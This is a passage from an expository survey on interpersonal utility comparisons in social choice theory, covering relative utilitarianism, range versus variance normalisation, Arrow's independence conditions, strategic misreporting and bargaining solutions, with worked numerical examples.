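If the utilities do share a unit, a planner who compares them only through that unit must add them up, provided the planner otherwise meets Arrow's conditions, with anonymity in place of the ban on dictators. The proof closely follows the one that d'Aspremont and Gevers gave for arbitrary lists of utilities. Here, though, the planner's rule covers only comparable lists, and there might have been too few of them for the argument to work. Caradonna and Raines show that there are enough, because any utility numbers one chooses for finitely many options belong to some comparable list.

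### Which units pass for lotteries?

Suppose the options are lotteries over a fixed set of prizes, everyone has vNM preferences, and there are at least as many people as prizes, with sufficiently varied tastes. Then only a few kinds of unit pass. With three prizes, this is because a third person, Cara, has a vNM utility that equals the sum of Ann's and Ben's after suitable rescaling. Adding a little of the unit raises Ann's utility at some rate. That rate can depend only on how well off Ann already is, since otherwise the addition could make her prefer one of two lotteries she likes equally. The same is true of Ben and Cara. But Cara's rate is the sum of Ann's and Ben's rates, and it must depend only on the sum of their utilities. So each person's rate must have the form av + b, where v is the person's vNM utility, a is the same for everyone, and b may differ.

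Only three kinds of unit pass the test. If a is 0, every speed is constant, so the comparable scales are vNM utilities, and adding them gives a weighted sum like Harsanyi's. This sum is relative utilitarianism if the unit moves probability from the worst prize to the best and everyone agrees which prizes those are. If b is 0, with each v measured from the worst prize, the comparable scales are logarithms of vNM utilities, and adding them is equivalent to multiplying the utilities, which gives the Nash product. If neither is 0, each scale is the logarithm of the sum of a vNM utility and a constant. For positive a, the resulting ranking gets closer to that of a weighted sum as the constants grow.

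This result is substantial because it unites rules that rest on quite different axioms and explains their difference as a choice of unit. But the planner still has to choose between the sum and the product, which can rank options differently, and the result does not determine the weights in the sum.

Any exchange rate between Ann and Ben can be justified by some common unit, as the three options A, M and B show. Ann's utilities for them are 10, 6 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 3 and 5. Let the unit be a transfer of 15 percentage points of probability to M, taken partly from A and partly from B. If 8 points come from A and 7 from B, Ann's expected utility rises by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and Ben's by 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.1. The transfer is worth the same to both on their original scales, so k, the multiplier on Ben's utilities, is 1 and A has the largest total. If 7.5 points come from each, Ann gains 0.15 and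 Ben 0.075, so k is 2 and M has the largest total. If 7 come from A and 8 from B, Ann gains 0.2 and Ben 0.05, so k is 4 and B has the largest total. As the points taken from A fall from just under 9 to just over 6, k rises from nearly 0 without limit.

Caradonna and Raines prove a more general version of this. If nobody's gradient is a combination of the others', any choice of scales has a common unit. This always holds when people care only about their own goods and an option specifies what each of them gets, since Ann's utility then changes only with Ann's goods and Ben's only with Ben's. In the example with m and g, the unit could be one m each, one g each, or one m for Ann and a thousand for Ben. The test can rule out some choices of scales when people have preferences over the same few things, such as lotteries over shared prizes or a common list of consumer goods.

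It determines more of the multipliers as the number of people grows. Suppose Cara's utilities for A, M and B are 10, 9 and 5, the sums of Ann's and Ben's. Once we choose k for Ben, the same 15 points determine Cara's multiplier, which is 1/2, 2/3 or 4/5 when k is 1, 2 or 4. With a million people and three prizes, a planner who adds vNM utilities has one ratio left to choose instead of 999,999. But if anyone's preferences are the exact reverse of Ann's, no unit passes, because no change pleases both of them.

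The remaining choice matters because a person's multiplier is 1 divided by what the unit is worth to him on his original scale. Brekke's point about money therefore applies to every unit of this kind. When the transfer takes 6.1 points from A and 8.9 from B, Ben barely benefits from it, so his other gains count 58 times as much as they did on his original scale. A planner who chooses this unit can describe it without mentioning anyone's tastes and can truthfully say that Ann and Ben value it equally on the resulting scales, but still has to explain why this transfer, rather than one that takes equally from A and B, should be their common unit.

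## Should everyone's utility be given the same range?

Relative utilitarianism counts a percentage point on Ann's 0–1 scale the same as one on Ben's. Nothing in their preferences requires this, so several economists have looked for axioms that do. To separate this question from that of which options to include, suppose at first that the reference set contains only A, M and B.

### Opposed preferences of equal strength

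Harsanyi's theorem says that society should maximise a weighted sum of vNM utilities, but leaves the weights open. Karni and Weymark determine them with one more axiom, called Impartiality. It applies when two people disagree about which of two lotteries is better and everyone else is indifferent between the lotteries. The strength of a person's preference is the difference between the two lotteries' utilities on that person's 0–1 scale. If the two people's preferences are equally strong, society must be indifferent.

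When Ann and Ben are the only people, the axiom determines their weights. Ann prefers A to B with strength 1, and Ben prefers B to A with strength 1, so society must be indifferent between A and B. On the 0–1 scale, A's weighted total is Ann's weight and B's is Ben's, so the weights must be equal. On the original scales this makes k equal to 2, and M wins.

If a third person, Cara, also prefers A to B, Impartiality no longer applies to that pair, so the proof needs other lotteries. Karni and Weymark assume that for each person there are two lotteries that matter to that person and leave everyone else indifferent. Suppose Ann's preference between her two lotteries has strength 0.2 and Ben's between his has strength 0.1. Replacing Ann's better lottery with an even mixture of her two lotteries reduces her strength to 0.1. A fair coin then decides whether the lottery comes from Ann's pair (heads)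 or Ben's pair (tails). One plan gives Ann's mixture on heads and Ben's worse lottery on tails, and the other gives Ann's worse lottery on heads and Ben's better one on tails. Ann prefers the first plan by 0.05, Ben prefers the second by 0.05, and nobody else cares. By Impartiality, society must be indifferent, so 0.05 times Ann's weight equals 0.05 times Ben's. The same construction works for any two people, so all the weights are equal.

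Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont had written that equal weights seemed impossible to derive without comparing society's rankings under different sets of preferences, for example before and after Ann and Ben swap tastes. Karni and Weymark need only one set of preferences, because they add information about how strong those preferences are.

But that information already determines the answer, because Impartiality requires us to treat equally strong claims equally, and the 0–1 scale determines which claims are equally strong. If we measured strength in noticeable steps instead, Impartiality would give every step the same weight, k would be 4, and B would win.

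Karni and Weymark offer three arguments for their measure and admit that all three are contentious. First, they say that a difference in probability is a natural measure of how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. Second, they say that vNM utilities are convenient, because the utilities of sure outcomes determine those of all lotteries. Third, they say that if Ann's and Ben's claims are equally strong when the choice is between A and B, they should still be equally strong when the choice is between a 40% and a 70% chance of A, with B otherwise. The second and third arguments hold for any vNM scale, whatever its unit, so they give no reason to prefer a common range. The first favours the 0–1 scale, but a percentage point of probability for Ann and one for Ben are chances of different things.

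The common range therefore rests mainly on the moral premise that we should treat people as equally capable of well-being. Karni and Weymark take this premise from Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that it rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". They accept that if there were an objective measure of each person's well-being, their rule would almost certainly not maximise its sum. But they argue that a rule based on such a measure would respond to differences in people's capacity for well-being, which may be unattractive. If so, that is a reason to give everyone the same range, though not for someone who wants the largest total of well-being.

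### Other routes to equal weights

Uzi Segal derived the rule in 2000 from the condition in his paper's title, *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad*. When a stock of goods is to be divided, a dictatorship gives the whole stock to one person. If Ann gets everything, her utility is 1 and Ben's is 0. If Ben gets everything, the numbers are reversed. A society that is indifferent between these two dictatorships must give Ann's and Ben's ranges the same weight. The condition is appealing because it treats people symmetrically in terms of goods. But someone who thinks Ben would get twice as much out of the stock as Ann has a reason to think his dictatorship would be less bad than hers.

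Edi Karni's earlier derivation, from 1998, compares levels of well-being instead of strengths of preference. As Karni and Weymark describe it, each person faces a separate lottery, and Karni assumes that people with the same chance of getting their best outcome rather than their worst are equally well off. Suppose one allocation gives Ann a 70% chance of her best outcome and Ben a 50% chance of his, and another gives Ann 50% and Ben 70%. Karni requires society to be indifferent between them. Because the two people only swap positions, this makes their weights equal without any claim about how much better a 70% chance is than a 50% chance. But it assumes that a 50% chance leaves Ann and Ben equally well off, even if Ann's worst outcome is a dull job and Ben's is prison.

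Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, keep the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem and use a planner's choices to find the rate at which the planner trades a percentage point on Ann's 0–1 scale against a point on Ben's. A planner who is indifferent between A and B trades these points one for one. A planner who uses k = 4 on the original scales trades two of Ann's points for one of Ben's. Under relative utilitarianism, the rate is always one for one, and they derive this rule from three axioms about how the rate may vary.

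*Separability* requires the rate between Ann and Ben to depend only on their preferences. This rules out, for example, giving Ann extra weight because her tastes are unlike everybody else's. If there are at least three people, it follows that each person's weight depends only on that person's own preferences. The rate between Ann and Cara is the rate between Ann and Ben multiplied by the rate between Ben and Cara. This product can't depend on Ben's preferences, so his effect on one rate must cancel his effect on the other.

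*Invariance* concerns changes in a person's preferences that leave their best and worst alternatives the same. Suppose everyone but Ann is indifferent among A, M and B, and Ann's utility for M falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while her other preferences stay the same. Before and after the change, some lottery over A and B is as good as M for everyone, so M is redundant. The axiom requires the planner's rate between Ann and anyone else to stay the same.

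Together with Separability, this condition makes Ann's weight the same whatever she prefers. We can turn Ann's preferences into Ben's by changing her utility for one option at a time. Her utilities for A, M and B start at (1, 0.6, 0) and become (1, 1, 0), then (0, 1, 0), then (0, 1, 1) and finally (0, 0.6, 1). At each step, one of the two unchanged options is at 1 and the other is at 0, so the planner's rate stays the same. The axiom therefore rules out a planner who gives Ann less weight because he thinks preferring A shows bad taste.

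Under *Anonymity*, it doesn't matter who holds which preferences, so the constant weights must be equal. Börgers and Choo prove the theorem for a large class of preferences that excludes, for example, cases where two people have identical tastes, and their construction needs more than six times as many options as people. They say their aim is descriptive. They ask which choices would reveal relative utilitarianism, and leave aside whether the axioms are good morality.

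Their axioms are a simpler version of those in Dhillon and Mertens, who weaken Arrow's IIA chiefly by letting social preferences respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. Instead of Separability, Dhillon and Mertens use a very weak monotonicity condition and continuity, which prevents certain jumps in society's ranking. According to Börgers and Choo, without continuity each person's weight could depend on how many others share the same preferences, so a planner could give less weight to members of large groups. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, instead required that society reach the same ranking whether it combines everyone's preferences at once or first combines them within groups. Börgers and Choo found errors in the published version and do not know whether its main result can be repaired.

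Continuity has to be formulated carefully here, because the ranking given by relative utilitarianism can change abruptly. Suppose Ann's utilities for A, M and B are (1, 0.5 + ε, 0) and Ben's are (0, 0.5 − ε/2, 1). The sums are 1, 1 + ε/2 and 1, so M is the best option for any positive ε, however small. At ε = 0, society is indifferent among all three. A tiny error in measuring utilities can therefore decide the ranking when people's preferences are almost exactly opposed.

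### One more toy against a life

Philosophers often call range normalisation the *zero-one rule*. Daniel Hausman, James Griffin, Richard Jeffrey and Frederic Schick, among others, have debated it. Critics find it absurd that a person with little at stake gets the same range as a person with everything at stake. In an example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce (2021), a planner chooses between x and y for five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the reference set contains only x and y, each of the four gains 1 from x and the fifth loses 1, so x has the higher total utility, 4 to 1.

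One reply is to put the children's lives into the reference set. Peitler and Schlag add four options, and in each a different one of the first four children dies. These options need only be conceivable, not available. Suppose that each of the four would accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of death for an extra toy. The toy is then worth 0.00001 on the 0–1 scale, and the four gain 0.00004 in total. The fifth child still loses nearly 1, so y has by far the higher total. About 100,000 children would each have to gain an extra toy to outweigh one death.

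This answers the objection as long as the wider set contains similar disasters for everyone. But like the health economists' scale, it treats the distance from worst to best as equal for everyone, though people may not feel it equally. It can also leave people worse off because of what they fear most. Suppose the wider set includes an option D, which Ann puts at −30 on her original scale and which Ben likes exactly as much as M. Ann's range grows from 10 to 40 while Ben's stays at 5, so k rises from 2 to 8. The totals become 10 for A, 30 for M and 40 for B. B is now chosen, which is the worst of the three available options for Ann, because she dreads D, even though D is not available.

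Defenders of the rule can say that a preference has no strength except relative to the same person's other preferences. Hausman argued that the zero-one rule is the only possible measure of preference satisfaction. But the rule can't show that people's best and worst outcomes matter equally to them, since it sets them equal by definition. *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (Gandjour 2024) reports a similar point that Ruth Weintraub made in 1998 against the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson had argued that we already compare other people's desires with our own whenever we interpret their behaviour. Weintraub replied that interpretation only forces us to give everyone the same scale, which doesn't reveal how strong anyone's desires are.

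A more meaningful zero wouldn't help because, as Gandjour points out, a utilitarian would still need a common unit. The philosopher Richard Bradley places zero at a prospect that leaves a person indifferent, with worse prospects below zero, whereas the zero-one rule places it at the person's least preferred option.

People's judgments about each other could supply the missing rate. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, notes that people weigh others against each other when they choose which charity to give to. He assumes that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else and agrees with each person about what is good for that person. Society adds up people's utilities for their own outcomes, and its rate between any two people is the geometric mean of everybody's rates. If Ann's choices imply that a step on Ben's original scale is worth half a step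 on hers, and Ben's choices imply that it is worth eight steps on hers, society's rate is the square root of 0.5 × 8, which is 2.

If the other four children would each give up a toy to save the fifth, Mori's rule would count this in the fifth child's favour. But it also counts indifference and contempt, so someone whom everybody neglects gets little weight, however much they stand to gain. Mori also gives up Harsanyi's Pareto condition. When only Ann's outcome is at stake, society follows her preference, and other people's views of how she should live affect only the weights.

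### Equal say

A defender of range normalisation can also drop the claim that it measures welfare. Each voter in an election has one vote, however strongly they feel, because they are entitled to an equal say. On this view, giving Ann and Ben the same range divides influence fairly. It doesn't follow that a life and a toy are equally important, and a society that uses the rule could protect the fifth child by not putting the choice to a vote. The reply suits decisions in which everyone has a comparable claim to be heard, such as where to hold a festival, much better than decisions about whom to save.

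But if the aim is equal say, it is not obvious why we should equalise the range. Sen objected in 1970 that other scales treat people just as symmetrically. For example, we could set each person's worst option to 0 and make their utilities for all the options add up to 1. Researchers in computational social choice, the study of algorithms for voting and dividing goods, usually do a version of this, making each person's utilities for all the items sum to 1, according to *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019). A person who wants only one of ten items then values it at 1, while a person who likes all ten equally values each at 0.1. If utilities for items add up, a scale from 0 for getting nothing to 1 for getting everything gives the same values. It gives different values if each person can have only one item, because the best item then scores 1 for both people.

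MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare a family of such rules. They mainly consider how someone unsure which moral theory is true should weigh the theories' verdicts against each other, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. They favour *variance normalisation*, which divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation so that everyone's utilities are equally spread out, with a variance of 1. The variance is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root.

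For Ann's utilities of 10, 6 and 0, the mean is 5.33 and the standard deviation is 4.11. For Ben's 0, 3 and 5, the mean is 2.67 and the standard deviation is 2.05, exactly half of Ann's before rounding, so variance normalisation sets k at 2 and selects M, just as range normalisation does. The two methods agree because Ann and Ben have the same three numbers on the 0–1 scale, 0, 0.6 and 1, in a different order, and any measure of spread that ignores the order is the same for both.

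Range and variance normalisation select different options when D is included. Suppose D has a 1% chance of coming up and A, M and B each have a 33% chance. If we weight the options by these chances, Ann's standard deviation is 5.39 and Ben's is 2.04, so variance normalisation sets k at about 2.6 and still selects M. Range normalisation sets k at 8 and selects B, because it ignores how unlikely D is. Variance normalisation limits the influence of extreme but unlikely options, which is an advantage if we want people to have an equal say across the decisions they are likely to face.

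Range and variance normalisation can also disagree when nobody has extreme fears. Suppose we replace D with four options that are not available today. Ann values two of them at 10 and two at 0, while Ben values all four at 3, and all seven options are equally likely to come up. The ranges are still 10 and 5, so range normalisation gives k = 2 and selects M. But Ann's standard deviation is 4.64 and Ben's is 1.36, so variance normalisation gives k of about 3.4 and selects B.

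Whether this is fair depends on what the scales are for. Ann has strong views about most of the seven options and Ben about only a few. With equal ranges, Ann's preferences would have more influence on the outcome over many decisions, and variance normalisation compensates Ben by giving him more influence where he cares. But if we want to compare what each person gains or loses from having B rather than M, it is hard to see why Ann's loss should count for less because she also has strong views about other options.

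MacAskill and his co-authors formalise equal say in two ways and ask which rules follow from reasonable axioms. Variance normalisation is the only rule they can derive with both formalisations, and they tentatively conclude that it is the best. With one, they can also derive range normalisation and a rule that equalises the average distance from the median option. With the other, they can also derive a rule that equalises the average gap between two options. Variance normalisation also has a simple geometric connection to equal say. If we subtract a person's mean from each of their utilities, complete indifference becomes a row of zeros and the standard deviation measures how far the person is from it, so equal variances put everyone the same distance from indifference.

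The argument against range normalisation is weaker than it may look, because range normalisation also follows from one of the formalisations. Variance normalisation also violates Börgers and Choo's Invariance axiom. If Ann's utility for M rises from 6 to 9, her best and worst utilities stay the same, but the standard deviation of her utilities rises from 4.11 to 4.50, so her weight falls. Someone who thinks M is redundant, because a lottery over A and B would serve Ann just as well, will object to the fall in weight. Those who think Ann's influence should depend on how often she has a lot at stake will reject Invariance.

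Variance normalisation also needs a way to count options. In the example with seven options, Ann values two of the additional ones at 10, and Ben values both at 3. Suppose these two are the same festival with blue or green tickets, and that the two options Ann values at 0 also differ only in ticket colour. If we count each pair as one option, there are five, and k falls from about 3.4 to 2.8, which is below 3, so M wins again. Range normalisation gives the same answer whether or not we merge duplicates, because they don't change anyone's highest or lowest value. MacAskill and his co-authors would weight options by the probability that a decision-maker will face them, which removes the dependence on how someone happens to list them. But then somebody must supply the probabilities, and Ann and Ben may disagree about those.

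Rescaling utilities separately for each decision can also leave everyone worse off over a series of decisions. Suppose that one decision could give Ann 10 or Ben 1, and another could give Ann 1 or Ben 10. With only two options, both range and variance normalisation treat each decision as a tie. They therefore permit choosing Ben in the first decision and Ann in the second, which gives each of them 1 when both could have had 10. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, makes a related objection to using variance normalisation to choose between moral theories: it can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory. Maximising the weighted total at an exchange rate that stays the same across decisions avoids this, because any series that was better for everyone would have a higher total.

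People can also gain by lying under equal say. Suppose Cara's 0–1 utilities for four options are 1, 0.6, 0 and 0, and Dan's are 0.2, 0.7, 1 and 0. The sums are 1.2, 1.3, 1 and 0, so Cara's second choice wins. If she claims that this option is worth only 0.4 to her, its sum falls to 1.1 and her favourite wins. The same lie works under variance normalisation. Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no normalisation that avoids a dictator and respects unanimous preferences is immune to lying. He had searched for a principled rule with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and wrote that in a certain sense the search had failed.

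## Which options should the range be taken over?

In 1951 Arrow considered the rule of adding 0–1 utilities and called it "extremely unsatisfactory". Fleurbaey and Zuber note that he credited the idea to Abraham Kaplan. Gonczarowski and Segev explain that he objected because adding a dominated option to the menu can change how the rule ranks the other options. One option dominates another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, so a group has no reason to choose the dominated one.

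Suppose the menu gains D, which Ann values at −30 and Ben now values at 0, so that A dominates it. As before, adding D raises k, the multiplier on Ben's original scale, from 2 to 8 and changes the winner from M to B. The 0–1 sum stays at 1 for A, rises from 1.2 to 1.5 for M, and rises from 1 to 1.75 for B. B would win if Ann gave D any value below −5, because k would then exceed 3.

A dominated option cannot raise anyone's best utility, because whatever dominates it is at least as good for everyone. It can only lower someone's worst, which widens that person's range and makes their other preferences count for less. Taking ranges over the Pareto frontier alone, as Gonczarowski and Segev do, would exclude D. Fleurbaey and Zuber make the broader objection that any new feasible option can change the ranking if it changes somebody's best or worst utility.

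### Two conditions in Arrow's framework

Arrow's binary version of IIA lets only people's rankings of two options affect how society ranks those two. Peitler and Schlag trace it to two separate conditions, one of which Arrow assumed without listing it.

The unlisted condition is *menu independence*, which requires the ranking of the remaining options to stay the same when an option leaves the menu. Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, imagined a community that must choose repeatedly among disarmament, cold war and hot war, although sometimes not all three are available. He compared it to a consumer whose wants stay constant while prices and income vary, and who applies a single ranking to whatever he can afford.

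The listed condition, IIA for *unavailable* options, requires that people's preferences about options outside the menu not affect the ranking of those on it. Together with menu independence, it implies the binary version. To rank A and M, we can shrink the menu to just these two, and by menu independence their ranking stays the same. B is now unavailable, so people's preferences about it cannot affect the ranking.

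Each way of taking the range violates one of these conditions. The menu-contingent rule, which takes the range over the menu, violates menu independence, since adding D to the menu changed its selection from M to B. But when D is off the menu, Ann's opinion of D has no effect on the selection. The setting-contingent rule, which takes the range over everything possible, selects B whether or not D is on the menu. But it violates IIA for unavailable options, because even with D off the menu, it would select M instead if Ann came to like D as much as B.

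Dropping menu independence does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result if we keep the binary version of IIA, because Arrow's proof needs only three options and so still works inside a single menu. Peitler and Schlag credit Sen with proving this in 1993.

### What the two theorems assume

Peitler and Schlag assume that the planner's ranking satisfies the vNM and Pareto conditions and does not depend on who holds which preferences. No rule can meet these requirements and both of Arrow's conditions, so they weaken one condition at a time, using the idea of a *comparable* option. An option is comparable to a set if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the set. M is comparable to A and B, because Ann finds it as good as a 60% chance of A and Ben finds it as good as a 60% chance of B. D is not comparable to A, M and B, because Ann prefers every lottery over them to D.

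If we keep IIA for unavailable options and weaken menu independence, so that the ranking must stay the same only when comparable options are removed, the planner must add 0–1 utilities over the menu. If we instead keep menu independence and weaken IIA, so that the planner must disregard preferences about unavailable options only when those options are comparable to the rest, the planner must add 0–1 utilities over all possible options. Both proofs require at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, which is eight for Ann and Ben. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

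The proof uses *polar* options, each of which is best for one person and worst for everyone else. Take the menu A, M, B and D, and imagine two more options, P, worth 10 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and Q, worth −30 to Ann and 5 to Ben. If only P and Q are on the menu, Ann wants P and Ben wants Q. Suppose the planner ranks P at least as high as Q. If Ann and Ben swap preferences, the planner must still do so, because it does not matter who holds which preferences. But the swap produces the original situation with the names of P and Q exchanged. If names don't matter either, the planner must also rank Q at least as high as P, so the two tie. (Peitler and Schlag do not assume that names don't matter here. They derive it by adding an exact copy of each option and then removing the originals.)

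By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Moving from P to Q lowers Ann's utility by 40 and raises Ben's by 5, so P and Q tie only if k is 8. If we add A, M, B and D to the menu, the tie remains, because all four lie within both people's ranges and so are comparable to P and Q. P and Q are also comparable to the other four, so we can remove them without changing the ranking. By IIA for unavailable options, the result holds even if nothing like P or Q exists.

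The exchange rate thus comes from counting Ann's whole range as equal to Ben's. The planner may not consider what P and Q are like, and anyone who thinks Ann's 40 matters more than Ben's 5 will object to this restriction.

Peitler and Schlag's theorems also depend on comparability. The Invariance axiom of Börgers and Choo covers only *redundant* options, those for which everyone is indifferent between the option and the same lottery over the others, and they note that it is much weaker than Arrow's condition. M is not redundant, because Ann needs a 60% chance of A to match it and Ben needs a 40% chance. Peitler and Schlag show that their theorems fail if "comparable" is replaced with "redundant", because the planner could then give people unequal weights that depend on which compromises are possible.

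### Does either condition deserve to be kept?

In the kindergarten case, the menu-contingent rule lets the fifth child die so that the other four can each have an extra toy. To reverse this, the planner has to consider what the four would think of dying themselves, an option that is not on the menu. Peitler and Schlag therefore use the case to argue against IIA for unavailable options.

Pearce (2021), who invented the case, draws a different lesson in *Individual and Social Welfare*. He notes that Arrow's binary condition holds trivially with only two options, and objects instead that a planner who knows only how people rank the options knows far too little. In a variation, the planner learns that the first four children shrugged and asked to go back to playing, while the fifth foresaw a crisis from which she would probably never emerge. This changes nobody's ranking, but it makes Pearce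 doubt that the majority's choice is worth it. A planner who understands what dying is like does not need to ask the other four how they would feel about it. On this view, a wider reference set substitutes for knowledge about people's lives, and it works here because all the children dread death.

Pearce also argues that a planner who knows only people's rankings should use the whole of each ranking. His planner is unsure what each option is like for each person and treats the rankings as evidence. If she respects unanimous preferences and treats people symmetrically, Arrow's theorem implies that she must violate the binary condition. He gives the example, suggested by Piotr Dworczak, of the judgment of Solomon, in which two women claim the same baby. One would rather lose the baby than see it cut in half, and the other would rather see it cut than lose it. Solomon gives the baby to the first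 woman. Each woman wants the baby for herself, so he can't decide from their preferences between the two realistic outcomes and instead uses how they rank a dominated option, cutting the baby in half.

Adding 0–1 utilities uses the same information and gives the baby to the wrong woman. Suppose the first woman scores keeping the baby at 1, losing it at 0.8 and cutting it at 0, while the second scores keeping it at 1, cutting it at 0.3 and losing it at 0. Giving the baby to the first totals 1, and giving it to the second totals 1.8. Solomon takes the first woman's willingness to give up the baby as evidence of love, but adding the scores treats it as partial satisfaction with losing the baby. Pearce gives a good reason to pay attention to dominated options, but not to let them set the range.

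Peitler and Schlag give a counterexample to menu independence, taken from Sen. A dinner guest may decline the last apple in a basket but take an apple if there are two. The second apple changes how he ranks taking an apple against taking nothing. We could preserve menu independence by treating taking the last apple and taking one of two as different acts, but if we may redescribe options whenever the menu changes, menu independence no longer rules anything out. The example shows that what is available can matter, but it doesn't support the way D mattered, because the guest is being polite to others at the table and no such reason connects D to the choice between M and B.

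Arrow defended his condition with a different example, which Pearce quotes. If a candidate dies after people have submitted their rankings, Arrow says, we should delete the name and use the rankings of the survivors. Suppose the candidates are A, M, B and D. The menu-contingent rule elects B. If D then dies, the same rule elects M, although D was at the bottom of both ballots. That change is hard to defend. The setting-contingent rule keeps B, as long as D still counts as possible. Pearce agrees that a loser's death should not unseat the winner. But if the winner dies, Pearce would still use how people ranked the others against the winner to choose a replacement. His view thus fits menu independence better than it fits a ban on information about unavailable options.

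Menu independence also matters when decisions come in a series. On a menu of two, each person's preferred option scores 1 and the other scores 0, so the menu-contingent rule is majority voting. (Dhillon suggests that her theorem generalises Kenneth May's characterisation of majority rule to larger sets of options.) Suppose one of Arrow's three voters ranks disarmament first, then cold war, then hot war. Another ranks them cold war, hot war, disarmament, and the third hot war, disarmament, cold war. If the options come up in pairs, two-to-one majorities move the community from hot war to cold war, from cold war to disarmament, and from disarmament back to hot war. The setting-contingent rule cannot cycle, because it uses the same scores for every pair.

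Peitler and Schlag recommend the setting-contingent rule for public policy, partly because governments often decide on one proposal after another. They recommend the menu-contingent rule for bargaining, where they think a fair share depends on what the parties could achieve together, and for cases in which nobody knows people's preferences over options outside the menu. This division is sensible, but it requires governments to list every possible option.

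### Who decides what is possible?

Dhillon and Mertens argue that any evidence that one person's preference is stronger than another's must come from comparisons with further options, so they give up Arrow's binary condition. But the universal set they have in mind, which contains everyone's best and worst options, may not exist. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that if more income is always better and income has no upper limit, nobody has a best outcome. Peitler and Schlag extend their theorems to infinitely many options, but only for people who have a best and a worst option. Sometimes the setting limits the options, as in their example of a market where no price falls below cost.

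Even when extremes exist, taking the range over them makes the exchange rate for ordinary decisions depend on them. Suppose the worst thing that could happen is worth −990 to Ann and −495 to Ben, and A and B are still their best options. Their ranges are 1,000 and 500, k is 2, and M wins. If Ben's worst is instead worth −195, k is 5 and B wins. So the choice between M and B depends on how Ann and Ben feel about terrible outcomes that neither has experienced. Measurement also becomes harder, because Ann's 0–1 utilities for A and M are now 1 and 0.996, and an error of 0.002 in her score for M is half the gap between them.

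Peitler and Schlag worry that a planner could handpick the reference set in the model of Sprumont's *Relative utilitarianism under uncertainty* (2019). For example, let E be an option worth 0 to Ann and −3 to Ben. A, M and B all dominate both D and E.

| Reference set | Ann's range | Ben's range | k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, M, B | 10 | 5 | 2 | M |
| A, M, B, D | 40 | 5 | 8 | B |
| A, M, B, E | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | A |

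A planner who wants B can justify including D in the range by saying that a responsible government considers that risk, and one who wants A can justify including E the same way. Only dominated options can't be justified like this, because everyone's weight stays positive. Peitler and Schlag would limit the planner to the menu or the full set of possibilities. That rules out a hand-picked list, but somebody still has to judge whether D is possible.

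### Proposing options and overstating dislikes

Under the menu-contingent rule, anyone who may add to the menu has the same power as this planner. Ben can propose D, which he does not want, and get B instead of M. Ann can respond with an option that Ben dreads. She needs one that he values below about −8.3 to bring back M, and one below −25 to get A. Each gains by proposing something worse for the other, and a still worse proposal can always undo the effect.

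Lying about one's preferences is more limited, because nobody can report a difference larger than 1 between two options. If the reference set is A, M and B, Ann cannot make A win outright by lying. She can lower M's total by scoring M at 0, but Ben gives B a 1, so A can at best tie with B. If a coin toss breaks the tie, Ann expects 5, less than the 6 she gets from M.

A wide reference set gives people more to gain by lying. With the ranges of 1,000 and 500, the honest totals for A, M and B are 1.990, 1.992 and 1.990, so M wins. If Ann claims that M and B would be as bad for her as the worst possible outcome, the totals become 1.990, 0.996 and 1, and A wins. Ben can get B with the corresponding lie. If both lie, A and B total 1 and M totals 0, so a coin toss gives them expected utilities of 5 and 2.5, instead of the 6 and 3 they would get if both were honest. Neither gains by being honest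 while the other lies. A planner might refuse to believe such extreme claims, but would then need an independent idea of how bad B is for Ann.

Universal lying does less damage in some settings. Sobel, in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, studies people who divide a stock of several goods and choose which utility functions to report, knowing that the planner will add the reported utilities on a 0–1 scale. In one possible equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing their own report, the allocation is that of a market where everyone starts with the same income (subject to certain constraints) and trades according to their true preferences. Under further conditions, every equilibrium in which nobody randomises gives an allocation of this kind. The allocation in such a market depends on how much of one good each person would give up for another, not on how strongly they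 claim to care. Ann and Ben, by contrast, have nothing to trade, because the winning option applies to both of them.

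## What exchange rate does a bargaining solution imply?

Suppose Ann and Ben have to settle the matter between themselves, with no planner to add up their utilities. If they can't agree, each gets some fallback. The pair of utilities they would then have is the *disagreement point*, which we first take to be (0, 0). A *bargaining solution* is a rule that selects an agreement using only the disagreement point and the utilities that each possible agreement would give the two people. Each of the best-known solutions implies a rate of exchange between Ann's gains and Ben's, which we can work out, even though it selects the same agreement whichever vNM scales we use and so seems not to compare their utilities.

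### The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

The solution John Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) maximises the product of the two people's gains over the disagreement point. The product is 10 × 0 = 0 for A, 6 × 3 = 18 for M and 0 × 5 = 0 for B. No lottery over the three gives a product above 18, so the Nash solution is M. If we double Ben's utilities, every product doubles and M still has the largest.

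Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution. It gives each person the same fraction of the largest gain they could get from any agreement the other would accept, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Ann could gain at most 10 and Ben at most 5. M gives each of them 60% of their maximum, and no lottery gives both of them more, so M is the solution here too.

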